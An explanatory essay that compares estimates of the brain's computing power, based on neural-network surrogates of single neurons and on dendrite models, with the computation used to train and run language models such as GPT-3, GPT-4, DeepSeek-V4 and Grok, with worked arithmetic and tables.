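In July 2026 the same group published a comparison of human and rat neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, describes the method. They kept the network at three layers of 128 channels and measured how well it could imitate each of 24 simulated neurons, whereas in the previous experiment they had looked for a network large enough to imitate a neuron well.

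Twelve of the neurons had shapes reconstructed from human tissue and twelve from rat tissue, with three cells per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 of the cortex. All had dendrites with the same passive membrane properties and no voltage-dependent sodium or calcium channels, so any local spikes there had to come from NMDA receptors. The human and rat models also had different synapses, based on measurements from each species.

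The group converts the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index, or FCI:

FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The denominator is the logarithm of 100, which is 2. The index is therefore 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9. For one human neuron the AUC was 0.99277, so 1000 × (1 − AUC) is 7.23, its logarithm is 0.86, and the index is 0.43. For a rat neuron with an AUC of 0.99763, the index is 0.19.

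The group has released its trained networks and all 24 scores as *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. For each neuron, it trained three networks from different random starting points and published the lowest of the three index values, which came from the network that imitated the neuron best. The accuracies below are for the networks that produced the published scores.

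| | Human neurons | Rat neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Index, lowest to highest | 0.31 to 0.43 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Average index | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| AUC, lowest to highest | 0.993 to 0.996 | 0.997 to 0.998 |
| Pairs ranked wrongly, per thousand | 4.3 to 7.2 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

Every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron, which is impressive for such a small sample. How large the difference looks depends on the scale. The average human index is 70 percent higher, and the network makes about twice as many ranking errors on human cells, but the accuracies differ by only about 0.003. The index uses a logarithm to spread out accuracies that are all just below 1. This is a reasonable way to compare good imitations, but an index of 0.38 against 0.22 doesn't mean a human neuron computes 1.7 times as much.

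Three-layer networks also reached a higher AUC on each of the 24 neurons than a seven-layer network had reached on the original layer 5 cell. The two results are not directly comparable, because that cell had active channels in its dendrites and received different input. But by the earlier study's standard, a three-layer network would count as a good fit for every human neuron in the sample.

The total surface area of the dendrites alone accounts for 74 percent of the variation in the index between cells, and adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raises this to 81 percent. Synapses also affect the index. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by much less. Human synapses in their models have both stronger currents and a steeper NMDA response. Changing either one alone raised the index slightly, while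 changing both raised it a good deal. In one human cell with human synapses, activating about 35 synapses on a single branch triggered the sharp rise of an NMDA spike, whereas with rat synapses the response was still roughly linear at 50.

Neuroscientists dispute this part of the model. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons generate NMDA spikes less readily than rodent neurons, which they attribute to human dendrites being wider. Aizenbud and colleagues cite this as a contrary result. If it holds in general, the gap between the species may be smaller than the index suggests, though their test with rat synapses implies that some of the gap would remain.

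The index ranks neurons by how hard they are to imitate with a network of fixed depth and width, and does not give a figure in FLOP/s. Aizenbud and colleagues say its values depend on the network they chose, although the order of the neurons stayed the same when they tested some of them with two-layer and seven-layer networks. Nothing in the study justifies multiplying Carlsmith's 2 × 10^21 by the ratio of the human and rat scores.

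The computing power needed to run the three-layer networks themselves is a separate quantity. Each network takes up 59 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so it has about 15 million weights. It uses each weight once per millisecond, which comes to about 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. This is slightly more than the seven-layer network needs, presumably because the newer networks read more inputs over a longer window. Although people remember the original result for its "seven layers", the number of layers is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic.

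### What the researchers conclude about brains and AI

Beniaguev and colleagues conclude that a cortical neuron is itself a "deep" processing unit, and that networks of such neurons may be considerably more powerful than their wiring suggests. They think the cortex differs from an ordinary artificial network in how it learns as well as in depth. In their account, learning changes only the first layer of each neuron's surrogate, where the synapses are, while the later layers stay fixed because they represent the cell's physical properties. They suggest that studying this arrangement could help people design AI.

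They also propose using the surrogate, which imitates the neuron, to find synapse strengths that would make the neuron recognise handwritten digits or sequences of sounds, and then checking whether the neuron can do so. Carlsmith thinks that success on a task thought to require a very large network would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. This seems right, because success would show the cell doing useful work, whereas the imitation experiments show only that its responses are hard to predict.

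Aizenbud and colleagues suggest a link between the complexity of single human neurons and human cognitive abilities, but acknowledge that the effect of that complexity on whole networks is still unclear. In the university's announcement, Steigman (2026) quotes Idan Segev, one of the study's leaders, calling a human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". The announcement says that single neurons have abilities comparable to those of a deep neural network, such as telling cats from dogs in images. The index can't establish that, because it measures how well a network predicts a cell's responses to random input, and a cell could be very hard to predict without being able to recognise anything.

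According to the announcement, the work may inspire AI systems built from units that are themselves deep and powerful, unlike the simple units in current models. Shapira and colleagues go further and describe the brain's abilities as far beyond those of present-day artificial systems, though they also write in the same review that people have built machines that rival and sometimes surpass human cognitive abilities. Engineers could build AI from such units because they might learn better or use less energy, even if a machine doesn't need 10^21 FLOP/s to do what people do.

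## Does a complex neuron have to mean a high estimate for the whole brain?

The single-neuron estimate of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s comes from multiplying the computing power needed to imitate one neuron by 10^11. A neuroscientist could agree that dendrites do a lot of processing and still reject that figure for reasons unrelated to language models. A much smaller network can imitate the same cell, and most of the brain's neurons are very different from that cell. A cell may also be hard to predict without doing much useful computation.

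### A smaller network for the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their convolutional network an upper bound, and it turned out to be a very loose one. Their network needed about 10 million parameters, or learned numbers, to reach an accuracy (AUC) of 0.991 on data from a simulated rat cell. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues trained a different kind of network on data from the same simulated cell. It needed about 53,000 parameters for the same accuracy, and a version that exploits the cell's branching needed about 8,000.

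Most of the saving seems to come from memory. A neuron's voltage depends on the input of the last few tens of milliseconds. A convolutional network stores nothing from one moment to the next, so it has to go through all of that input again every millisecond. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, or ELM neuron, keeps a running summary in about 20 numbers, its memory units. Every millisecond it does the following:

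- It updates a trace for each of the cell's 1,278 inputs. A spike changes the trace, which then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
- A small network with one hidden layer of 40 units reads the traces and the memory units, and proposes a change, Δm, to each memory unit.
- Each memory unit fades a little and absorbs the change: m(new) = κ × m(old) + λ(1 − κ) × Δm. Here κ = e^(−1/τ), where τ is the unit's time constant in milliseconds, and λ sets how fast new information comes in.
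- Weighted sums of the memory units give the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

With a τ of 25 milliseconds, κ is 0.96, so a memory unit keeps 96 percent of its value from one millisecond to the next. Time constants around that length worked best. Memory also helps without this design. A long short-term memory network, a standard type from 1997, reached the same accuracy with 266,000 parameters.

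The branched version first adds up the inputs in 45 overlapping groups of 100 neighbours and passes only the 45 totals to the small network. This works because neighbouring inputs in the data usually sit next to each other on the same dendrite. When Spieler and colleagues ignored that order, accuracy fell. With groups of 65 and only 15 memory units, the network had 5,329 parameters and still scored 0.9915. Plain addition therefore seems to be nearly enough within a stretch of dendrite, as long as a nonlinear step follows.

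The cell is still more complicated than a point neuron, although reproducing its behaviour takes much less computation than the first surrogate suggested. A standard point-neuron model fitted to the same data scored only 0.912, so it wrongly ranked 88 pairs in a thousand instead of eight or nine. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the fitted model seems never to have reached its own firing threshold. The ELM neuron also did clearly worse without its hidden layer, or with fewer than 10 to 20 memory units.

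If a program uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the ELM neuron takes about 10^8 FLOP/s and the branched version about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are about 10^19 and 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Parameter counts can mislead, but here the layer sizes give much the same answer. In the ELM neuron, 1,278 traces and 20 memory units feed 40 hidden units, which feed 20 memory units, for a total of 52,720 multiply-and-add operations. In the branched version, the fading of 4,500 traces adds noticeably to the count, and the whole-brain total rises to about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Because all the traces fade at the same rate, a more efficient program could fade the 45 group totals instead and process a synapse only when a spike arrives. That would leave about 7,000 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Spieler and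 colleagues also compared the networks by FLOP and found the ELM neuron more accurate than the earlier designs for any given amount of computation.

Unlike the seven-layer surrogate, both networks also seem to take less computation than simulating the cell directly. The ELM neuron uses about an eighth of the rough estimate for a direct simulation, and the branched version about a fiftieth. These are upper bounds for one simulated rat cell, since someone may find a smaller network. Human cells were harder to imitate in the July 2026 comparison, so an ELM neuron for a human cell would probably have to be somewhat larger.

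### Most neurons are small

The sum also treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. Of the 86 billion neurons in the 2009 count, about 69 billion were in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and only about 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex. Nearly all the cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are among the smallest neurons in the brain. A typical granule cell has about four short dendrites and a handful of inputs, while the layer 5 cell model has 639 compartments.

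Counting only cortical neurons divides each total by about six:

| Surrogate for each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | 10^11 neurons | 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Long short-term memory network | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 | 9 × 10^18 |
| ELM neuron | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Branched ELM neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |

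The cerebellum adds to the estimate, but not by much. A single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, which is generous for a granule cell, takes about 10^6 FLOP/s, so the 69 billion granule cells would take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Purkinje cells have far more elaborate dendritic trees than pyramidal cells, but there are only about 30 million of them. Even if each needed a hundred times as much computation as a layer 5 cell, together they would add less than a fifth to the cortical total.

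The table's column for the cortex is still crude. It treats all 16 billion cortical neurons as layer 5 pyramidal cells, which are among the largest in the cortex, so it probably overstates the total. It also uses a rat's cell to represent a human's, which probably understates the total. I would not put much weight on the difference between 3 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^18.

### What a branching tree can cost

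Carlsmith also gives a general reason to expect that modeling dendrites takes little computation. He credits it to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic. On this view, much of what dendrites do amounts to adding up a subset of the neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the total. Because the branches of a dendritic tree only merge on the way to the cell body, the number of these steps can't exceed the number of inputs.

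Carlsmith's example allows one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear step:

- A point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, which takes 1,010 FLOP.
- A neuron with ten branches adds 100 inputs on each and applies a nonlinear function to each total, which takes 1,100 FLOP. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies its own function, for another 20. The total is 1,120.

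The second neuron can do things the first can't, with 11 percent more arithmetic. Each additional branch adds 11 FLOP, and Carlsmith puts the largest possible increase at about a factor of 11. The answer would be very different if every branch received input from every synapse or every other branch, as units in an ordinary network layer do, but dendrites aren't built that way.

However, as Carlsmith himself points out, the example counts computation for all 1,000 inputs at every time step, whereas his low estimates count it for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. The point neuron then needs about 11 FLOP per millisecond, nearly all of it for the nonlinear step. A neuron with 100 branches that recomputes every branch each millisecond needs about 1,100. For 10^11 neurons, the totals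 are about 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, so dendrites can raise a low estimate considerably.

They still don't lead to 10^21 FLOP/s. Suppose every synapse had its own nonlinear step and the program recomputed all of them every millisecond. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, the whole brain would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, about the same as the ELM totals. Most models of dendrites use far fewer branches than a neuron has synapses, and a program may not have to recompute them every millisecond.

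Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted liked the tree argument. Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, did not accept the appeal to how little compute small multi-layer networks need to model dendrites. The tree argument also has gaps. It assumes that each nonlinear step is simple, and spikes that travel from the cell body back into the dendrites carry information the wrong way along the tree. The branched ELM neuron gives the argument only partial support, because its hidden units each take all 45 group totals as input, which a strict tree would not allow.

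Druckmann also thinks it isn't obvious that the detailed compartment models neuroscientists generally use are good enough to capture what a neuron does. This is the more serious worry, because every surrogate in the table imitates one of those models. If the models leave out something important, so do all the surrogates, whatever their size.

### Hurricanes and handwritten digits

Even if imitating a neuron took 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, it wouldn't follow that the neuron does that much useful work. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's other jobs.

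A neuron is more plausibly a computer than a hurricane is, because evolution shaped it to process signals. Some of what makes it hard to predict probably serves a purpose. But the imitation experiments can't separate the useful parts from the side effects of being a living cell, and a higher accuracy score doesn't help. Stephen Baccus, another of Carlsmith's experts, noted that such scores don't measure what a spike means. A model might predict nearly every spike but miss the ones that signal a tiger in the bushes.

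People who favour low estimates sometimes make the opposite mistake of assuming that a neuron with a small output must do little computation. A neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send out about ten, and several experts took this as a sign that its processing must be simple. Carlsmith thinks there may be a good argument here, but as it stands it doesn't establish that conclusion. Factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took some 900 years of processor time, although the number and its factors would fit in a short paragraph.

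Training a neuron to do a task would be more informative. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed classifying handwritten digits, and Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it. Digits may also be too easy to be a good test. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, trained ten simplified neurons, one for each digit, with six dendritic compartments each. The neurons learned to respond most strongly to their own digits. A linear classifier, which only computes one weighted sum per digit, did better, though it had a different number of parameters. Classifying digits therefore wouldn't show that a neuron can do what a seven-layer network does, and a neuron would have to succeed at a task that simple methods fail at to show that.

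Spieler and colleagues ran that sort of test on the ELM neuron. In a task called Pathfinder, a network reads an image one pixel at a time and decides whether a path connects two dots, so guessing is right half the time. A single ELM neuron with 150 memory units was right about 72 percent of the time. On a harder version with 16,000 pixels, it was right 77 percent of the time, while a standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, failed to learn the task. That is impressive for a single neuron, but this one is much bigger than the ELM neuron that imitates a cortical cell. With 25 memory units, accuracy on the ordinary version fell to 63 percent, and with ten it fell to 57 percent. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about what real neurons can learn, partly because real neurons are unlikely to use the same training method.

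Dendrites can be useful at a much smaller scale. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) built a task with 200 inputs and four classes. Each input on its own behaves the same in every class, and the classes differ only in which inputs rise and fall together. A single layer of simple units can't tell the classes apart, but four neurons with small dendritic trees could if their dendrites responded nonlinearly and their synapses could move during training. Such a neuron, with seven compartments and 280 synapses, needs less than a thousand FLOP to process an input pattern, while the seven-layer surrogate uses about 20 million FLOP for each millisecond of a cell's activity.

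### Networks of complex units

A brain contains billions of neurons, so the effect of complex units on a network matters more than what one can do alone. If complex units are worth having, an engineer with a fixed budget should prefer fewer of them to many simple ones, at least up to a point.

Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, looked for that point. They connected ELM neurons into networks and trained them on two tasks: adding two spoken digits, and predicting the next character in text from Wikipedia. Each network had a budget of P parameters to divide among N neurons, so that

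P = N × (k_e + k_c),

where k_e is the number of parameters inside each neuron and k_c the number for its incoming connections. More neurons helped, and so did more complex neurons. When the budget was fixed, the best networks lay between the extremes. On the text task, the best split at one budget was 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. At four times the budget, it was 1,024 neurons with 25. The best level of complexity hardly changed when they fixed the number of FLOP instead of the number of parameters.

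Their explanation treats each neuron as a noisy channel. The useful information in a layer is roughly

I = ½ × Σ log2(1 + s × i^(−β)), summed from i = 1 to N.

The signal-to-noise ratio s rises with complexity as (γ × k_e)^α, where γ is a constant, until it reaches a ceiling. The exponent β describes redundancy: the larger it is, the more each additional neuron repeats what others already represent. In the text networks β was about 1.17, which makes the hundredth strongest pattern of activity less than half a percent as strong as the first. Adding neurons therefore soon contributes little that is new, so the existing ones are worth improving. But α was only about 0.07, so making a neuron ten times as complex raises its signal-to-noise ratio by just 18 percent. With 1,024 neurons, the gains stopped at about 20,000 internal parameters per neuron.

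The best networks had roughly 3,000 to 6,000 parameters per neuron, including connections, judging by their layer sizes. The two branched ELM neurons that imitate a rat's cortical cell have 5,329 and 8,104 parameters. The similarity may well be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that complex neurons are a sensible way to build a network.

This somewhat weakens the single-neuron argument, because in these experiments a network with a given budget can have more complex neurons only by having fewer of them. We can therefore infer little about the size of a network's budget from the complexity of its neurons. A defender of high estimates can fairly reply that larger budgets favoured more neurons as well as more complex ones, and that the brain has many complex neurons. But the experiments stop at a few thousand neurons, and the networks were not especially good at the task. The reference network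 needed 1.65 bits to encode each character, compared with 0.97 for an earlier Transformer. Larger budgets may also not favour more complex units in other kinds of network. When Spieler and colleagues trained small Transformers, whose attention heads are the closest thing to separate units, larger budgets favoured more heads of about the same size.

Safaai and colleagues compared neurons with and without dendrites more directly. Their networks classified small colour photographs into ten categories, using up to 64 neurons whose outputs fed a trained readout. Some neurons had 120 dendritic compartments, either all attached to the cell body or arranged in four levels of branching. Others had only a cell body, with the same number of excitatory and inhibitory contacts. They also tried two rules for combining excitation E and inhibition I. Leaving out the input from other branches, these were

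additive: u = E − I

shunting: u = E / (1 + E + I).

Shunting is closer to biology because inhibition at a real synapse often makes the membrane leakier, which divides the response instead of subtracting from it.

In small populations with few contacts, neurons with either kind of dendritic tree outperformed neurons without dendrites, but the advantage shrank as the population grew. With 64 neurons and 600 contacts of each type, the shallow tree had a small advantage under the additive rule and no clear advantage under shunting. On clean images, four levels of branching were no better than one when the networks had equal resources. The shrinking advantage is the opposite of what would support the single-neuron argument, though extrapolating from 64 neurons to 16 billion would be rash.

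When Safaai and colleagues added noise to the images, neurons with more levels of branching and shunting inhibition kept more of their accuracy, although the additive rule did better with large changes in overall brightness. Real synapses are also noisy and often release no transmitter when a spike arrives, so a brain might need elaborate dendrites to compute reliably. A digital computer doesn't have this noise and could do without such dendrites.

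## How much compute do GPT-3, GPT-4 and later models use?

Estimates of the brain's computing power depend on guesses about which biological details matter. Estimating a language model's compute requires much less guesswork, because its program specifies every multiplication and addition. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of its total compute. If not, outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, benchmark scores or prices, and they can easily be wrong by a factor of two or five.

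### Two FLOP to run, six to train

To process a token, the program turns it into a list of numbers and passes the list through the model's layers, which is called the forward pass. Each parameter, or weight, is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

Training adds a backward pass. The program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. At each layer it computes two sets of derivatives, one for adjusting that layer's weights and one for continuing the calculation in the layer below. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token and training takes about 6N in total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues,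 2020) used these rules to compare models of very different sizes, and most later estimates rely on them.

Some training programs do more arithmetic than the usual figure of 6N, which covers only what the training method requires. To save memory, they throw away intermediate results and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as an extra forward pass, which brings the total to about 8N.

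Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a model draws on the earlier tokens in its context, meaning the text it is working from. Suppose a model has L layers and represents each token by d numbers. In every layer, comparing the current token with one earlier token takes about 2d FLOP, and drawing information from that token takes another 2d. The last token in a context of S tokens therefore needs 4LSd FLOP for attention. The first has almost nothing to look back at, so the average is half as much. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, derives the same average for training, which gives

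running: 2N + 2LSd FLOP per token

training: 6N + 6LSd FLOP per token.

The formula for running a model assumes that the program keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Without them, it would have to reprocess the whole context for every new token.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published all the figures needed to apply these formulas to GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens.

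- Training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Running it takes 2 × 174.6 billion, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token.
- Attention adds at most 4 × 96 × 2,048 × 12,288, or about 10^10 FLOP, for the last token in GPT-3's full context of 2,048 tokens. That is less than 3 percent of the cost of running it.

Someone who speaks at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second. At that speed GPT-3 uses 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and at ten tokens a second it uses 3.5 × 10^12. It must also process its prompt, which takes the same amount of compute per token. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 7 × 10^14 FLOP, although the chips can process those tokens together instead of one after another.

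Attention takes much more compute in long contexts. In a model of GPT-3's shape with a context of 100,000 tokens, the last token would need 4.7 × 10^11 FLOP for attention alone, more than for all the weights. With a million tokens, the total for the last token would be more than fourteen times the figure for a short context. Developers have since changed the design of attention to avoid much of this computation, so estimates based on GPT-3's shape overstate how much compute current models use in long contexts.

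### GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, so all figures for these are estimates. The usual estimate of its training compute comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch used the hardware and the length of the training run to estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 67 times GPT-3's total. It labels the estimate "low-precision".

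According to widely circulated leaks, which OpenAI has not confirmed, the company used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the number format common in training. At full speed for 95 days, all of them would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is about a third of that, which is plausible because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

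The amount of compute needed to run GPT-4 is less certain. According to unconfirmed leaks, it has about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for each token. If so, GPT-4 uses 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute by 6 × 280 billion gives about 12.5 trillion training tokens, which is plausible for a model of that time. This only weakly supports the leaked figures, because the leaks may all come from the same source.

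An error in the leaked number of active parameters would matter little here, because even if GPT-4 used all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token, it would need only 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful comparison because Meta published its size and the amount of training data. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and running it takes 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates, with high confidence, that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both numbers are somewhat higher than the estimates for GPT-4, so companies could at least build and run a model with GPT-4's estimated compute at the time.

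### Newer models with fewer active parameters

Many newer models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. They contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Adding experts lets a model store more without increasing the arithmetic per token. The Korean model A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters in total and 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), both models use 33 billion parameters per token.

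The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes these counts too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares three of its models:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token, without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^10 |

V4-Pro, the largest of them, uses little more than a quarter of GPT-3's arithmetic per token, and V4-Flash uses about 7 percent. V4-Flash also outperforms V3.2 on a wide range of benchmarks with about a third as much arithmetic. In September 2026 DeepSeek released another small model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists it with 8 or 16 billion active parameters and describes it as equal to V4-Pro before either had further training. Even at 16 billion, it needs a third as much computation per token as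 V4-Pro.

So the compute needed to run a model doesn't simply rise with its ability. Training now takes more compute because developers use far more text. Each trillion tokens of training for V4-Pro takes 6 × 49 billion × 10^12, or 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost as much as all of GPT-3's training.

The planned hardware gives a rough estimate of A.X K2's training compute. Its developers budgeted for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 processors, each with a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, that is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips averaged a third of their peak, as in the estimate for GPT-4, the total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train 33 billion active parameters on roughly 12 trillion tokens. If training used 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on these chips, the total could be twice as high.

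How much computation a FLOP represents also depends on the number format. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses four bits for each weight in most of its experts. Multiplying such short numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying the 32-bit numbers that people often assume when they estimate the brain's FLOP/s. Counting both kinds of multiplication as one FLOP exaggerates how much computation newer models use, so the comparison favors high brain estimates.

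### The largest training runs

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it calls the Claude figure speculative. It estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and was the first model above 10^26.

Epoch AI's overview of its data, which includes files from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. There may be larger runs, since the companies with the strongest models of 2026 don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept to that pace after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, one at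 the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure extrapolates the trend and isn't an estimate for any particular model.

Epoch AI often has to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which tend to rise with compute. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 10^24. Errors of this size matter less in a comparison with brain estimates, which span seven orders of magnitude, than they would in enforcing a legal limit on training compute.

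Newer models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more for GPT-5 when experiments are included. Final runs are only a small part of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about 12 percent of research and development compute at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, which is similar to the share at OpenAI. Including experiments could therefore multiply a training total by about eight, but it would not change how much compute the finished model needs to run.

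Reinforcement learning also complicates the 6N rule. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing each token takes 2N FLOP and learning from it takes another 6N, so the total is at least 8N per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives a fuller cost model that also covers the separate networks that may score the answers. For a model that learned to reason this way, the amount of training text alone does not determine the training compute.

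There is no official figure for Grok 4's size either. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes this as double the size of the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. If Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters and uses every one for each token, it needs 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, excluding attention. This is a rough ceiling, because Grok 4 probably uses far fewer parameters per token.

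The same article reports that Musk's engineers were training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters in April 2026, and that Grok 5 had not appeared by early December. Even a model that used all 10 trillion parameters for every token would need only 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s to generate ten tokens a second.

### Reasoning, parallel attempts and teams

These rates are for one copy of a model writing one text. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which increases the computation per answer but not the rate. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, it takes nearly seven minutes and uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP, but its rate stays at about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

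The rate rises if the model has to finish sooner. To write those 20,000 tokens in ten seconds, it would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The rate also rises if the model makes many attempts in parallel and then chooses among them. Sixty-four attempts at 50 tokens a second each take about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

A team of agents, meaning copies of a model that use tools and work on parts of a problem, can use much more compute. Suppose a hundred agents run a model with a trillion active parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3, and each writes 50 tokens a second. Writing alone takes 10^16 FLOP/s. Agents also read files, test results and one another's messages. If each reads ten new tokens for every token it writes, the team uses about 10^17 FLOP/s, a tenth of the lowest of the high brain estimates. The gap therefore depends heavily on whether one counts a single copy or the whole team.

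*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports the measured speed of V4-Flash on four AMD MI250 accelerators, which together have a nominal peak of about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The last column below counts 2 FLOP per active parameter and ignores attention.

| Work | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one text | 89 | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| Writing 64 texts at once | 1,327 | 3.5 × 10^13 |
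| Reading 16 prompts of about 16,000 tokens | 10,263 | 2.7 × 10^14 |

When the chips generate a single text, they must fetch the active weights from memory for every token, and they use less than 0.2 percent of their nominal arithmetic capacity. Generating many texts together raises the total speed fifteenfold because one fetch can serve several texts, although each text grows by only about 21 tokens a second. Processing a prompt is even more efficient, because all its tokens are available in advance. Counting the chips a model runs on can therefore greatly overstate how much arithmetic it does.

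### A ceiling from the price of the HAWK attack

Price can give an upper limit on a model's computation even if the developer keeps the model's size secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several agents running Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for access to the model.

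If that price at least covered the rent of the processors (GPUs), the team's average rate can't have exceeded

FLOP/s = F × C / (p × T),

where C is the price of the work, T the number of hours, p the rent for one GPU-hour and F the peak FLOP/s of one GPU. Assume a rent of $2 an hour and a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about right for Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Then:

- $100,000 pays for 50,000 GPU-hours.
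- Spread over 60 hours, that is about 830 GPUs running at the same time.
- At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they can perform at most 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The whole project could then have used up to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little more than half the compute used to train GPT-3.

The ceiling moves in direct proportion to most of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Ceiling (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| $2 per GPU-hour and 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU | 8 × 10^17 |
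| GPUs cost $1 an hour | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| GPUs cost $4 an hour | 4 × 10^17 |
| Anthropic charged only half of what the GPUs cost | 1.7 × 10^18 |
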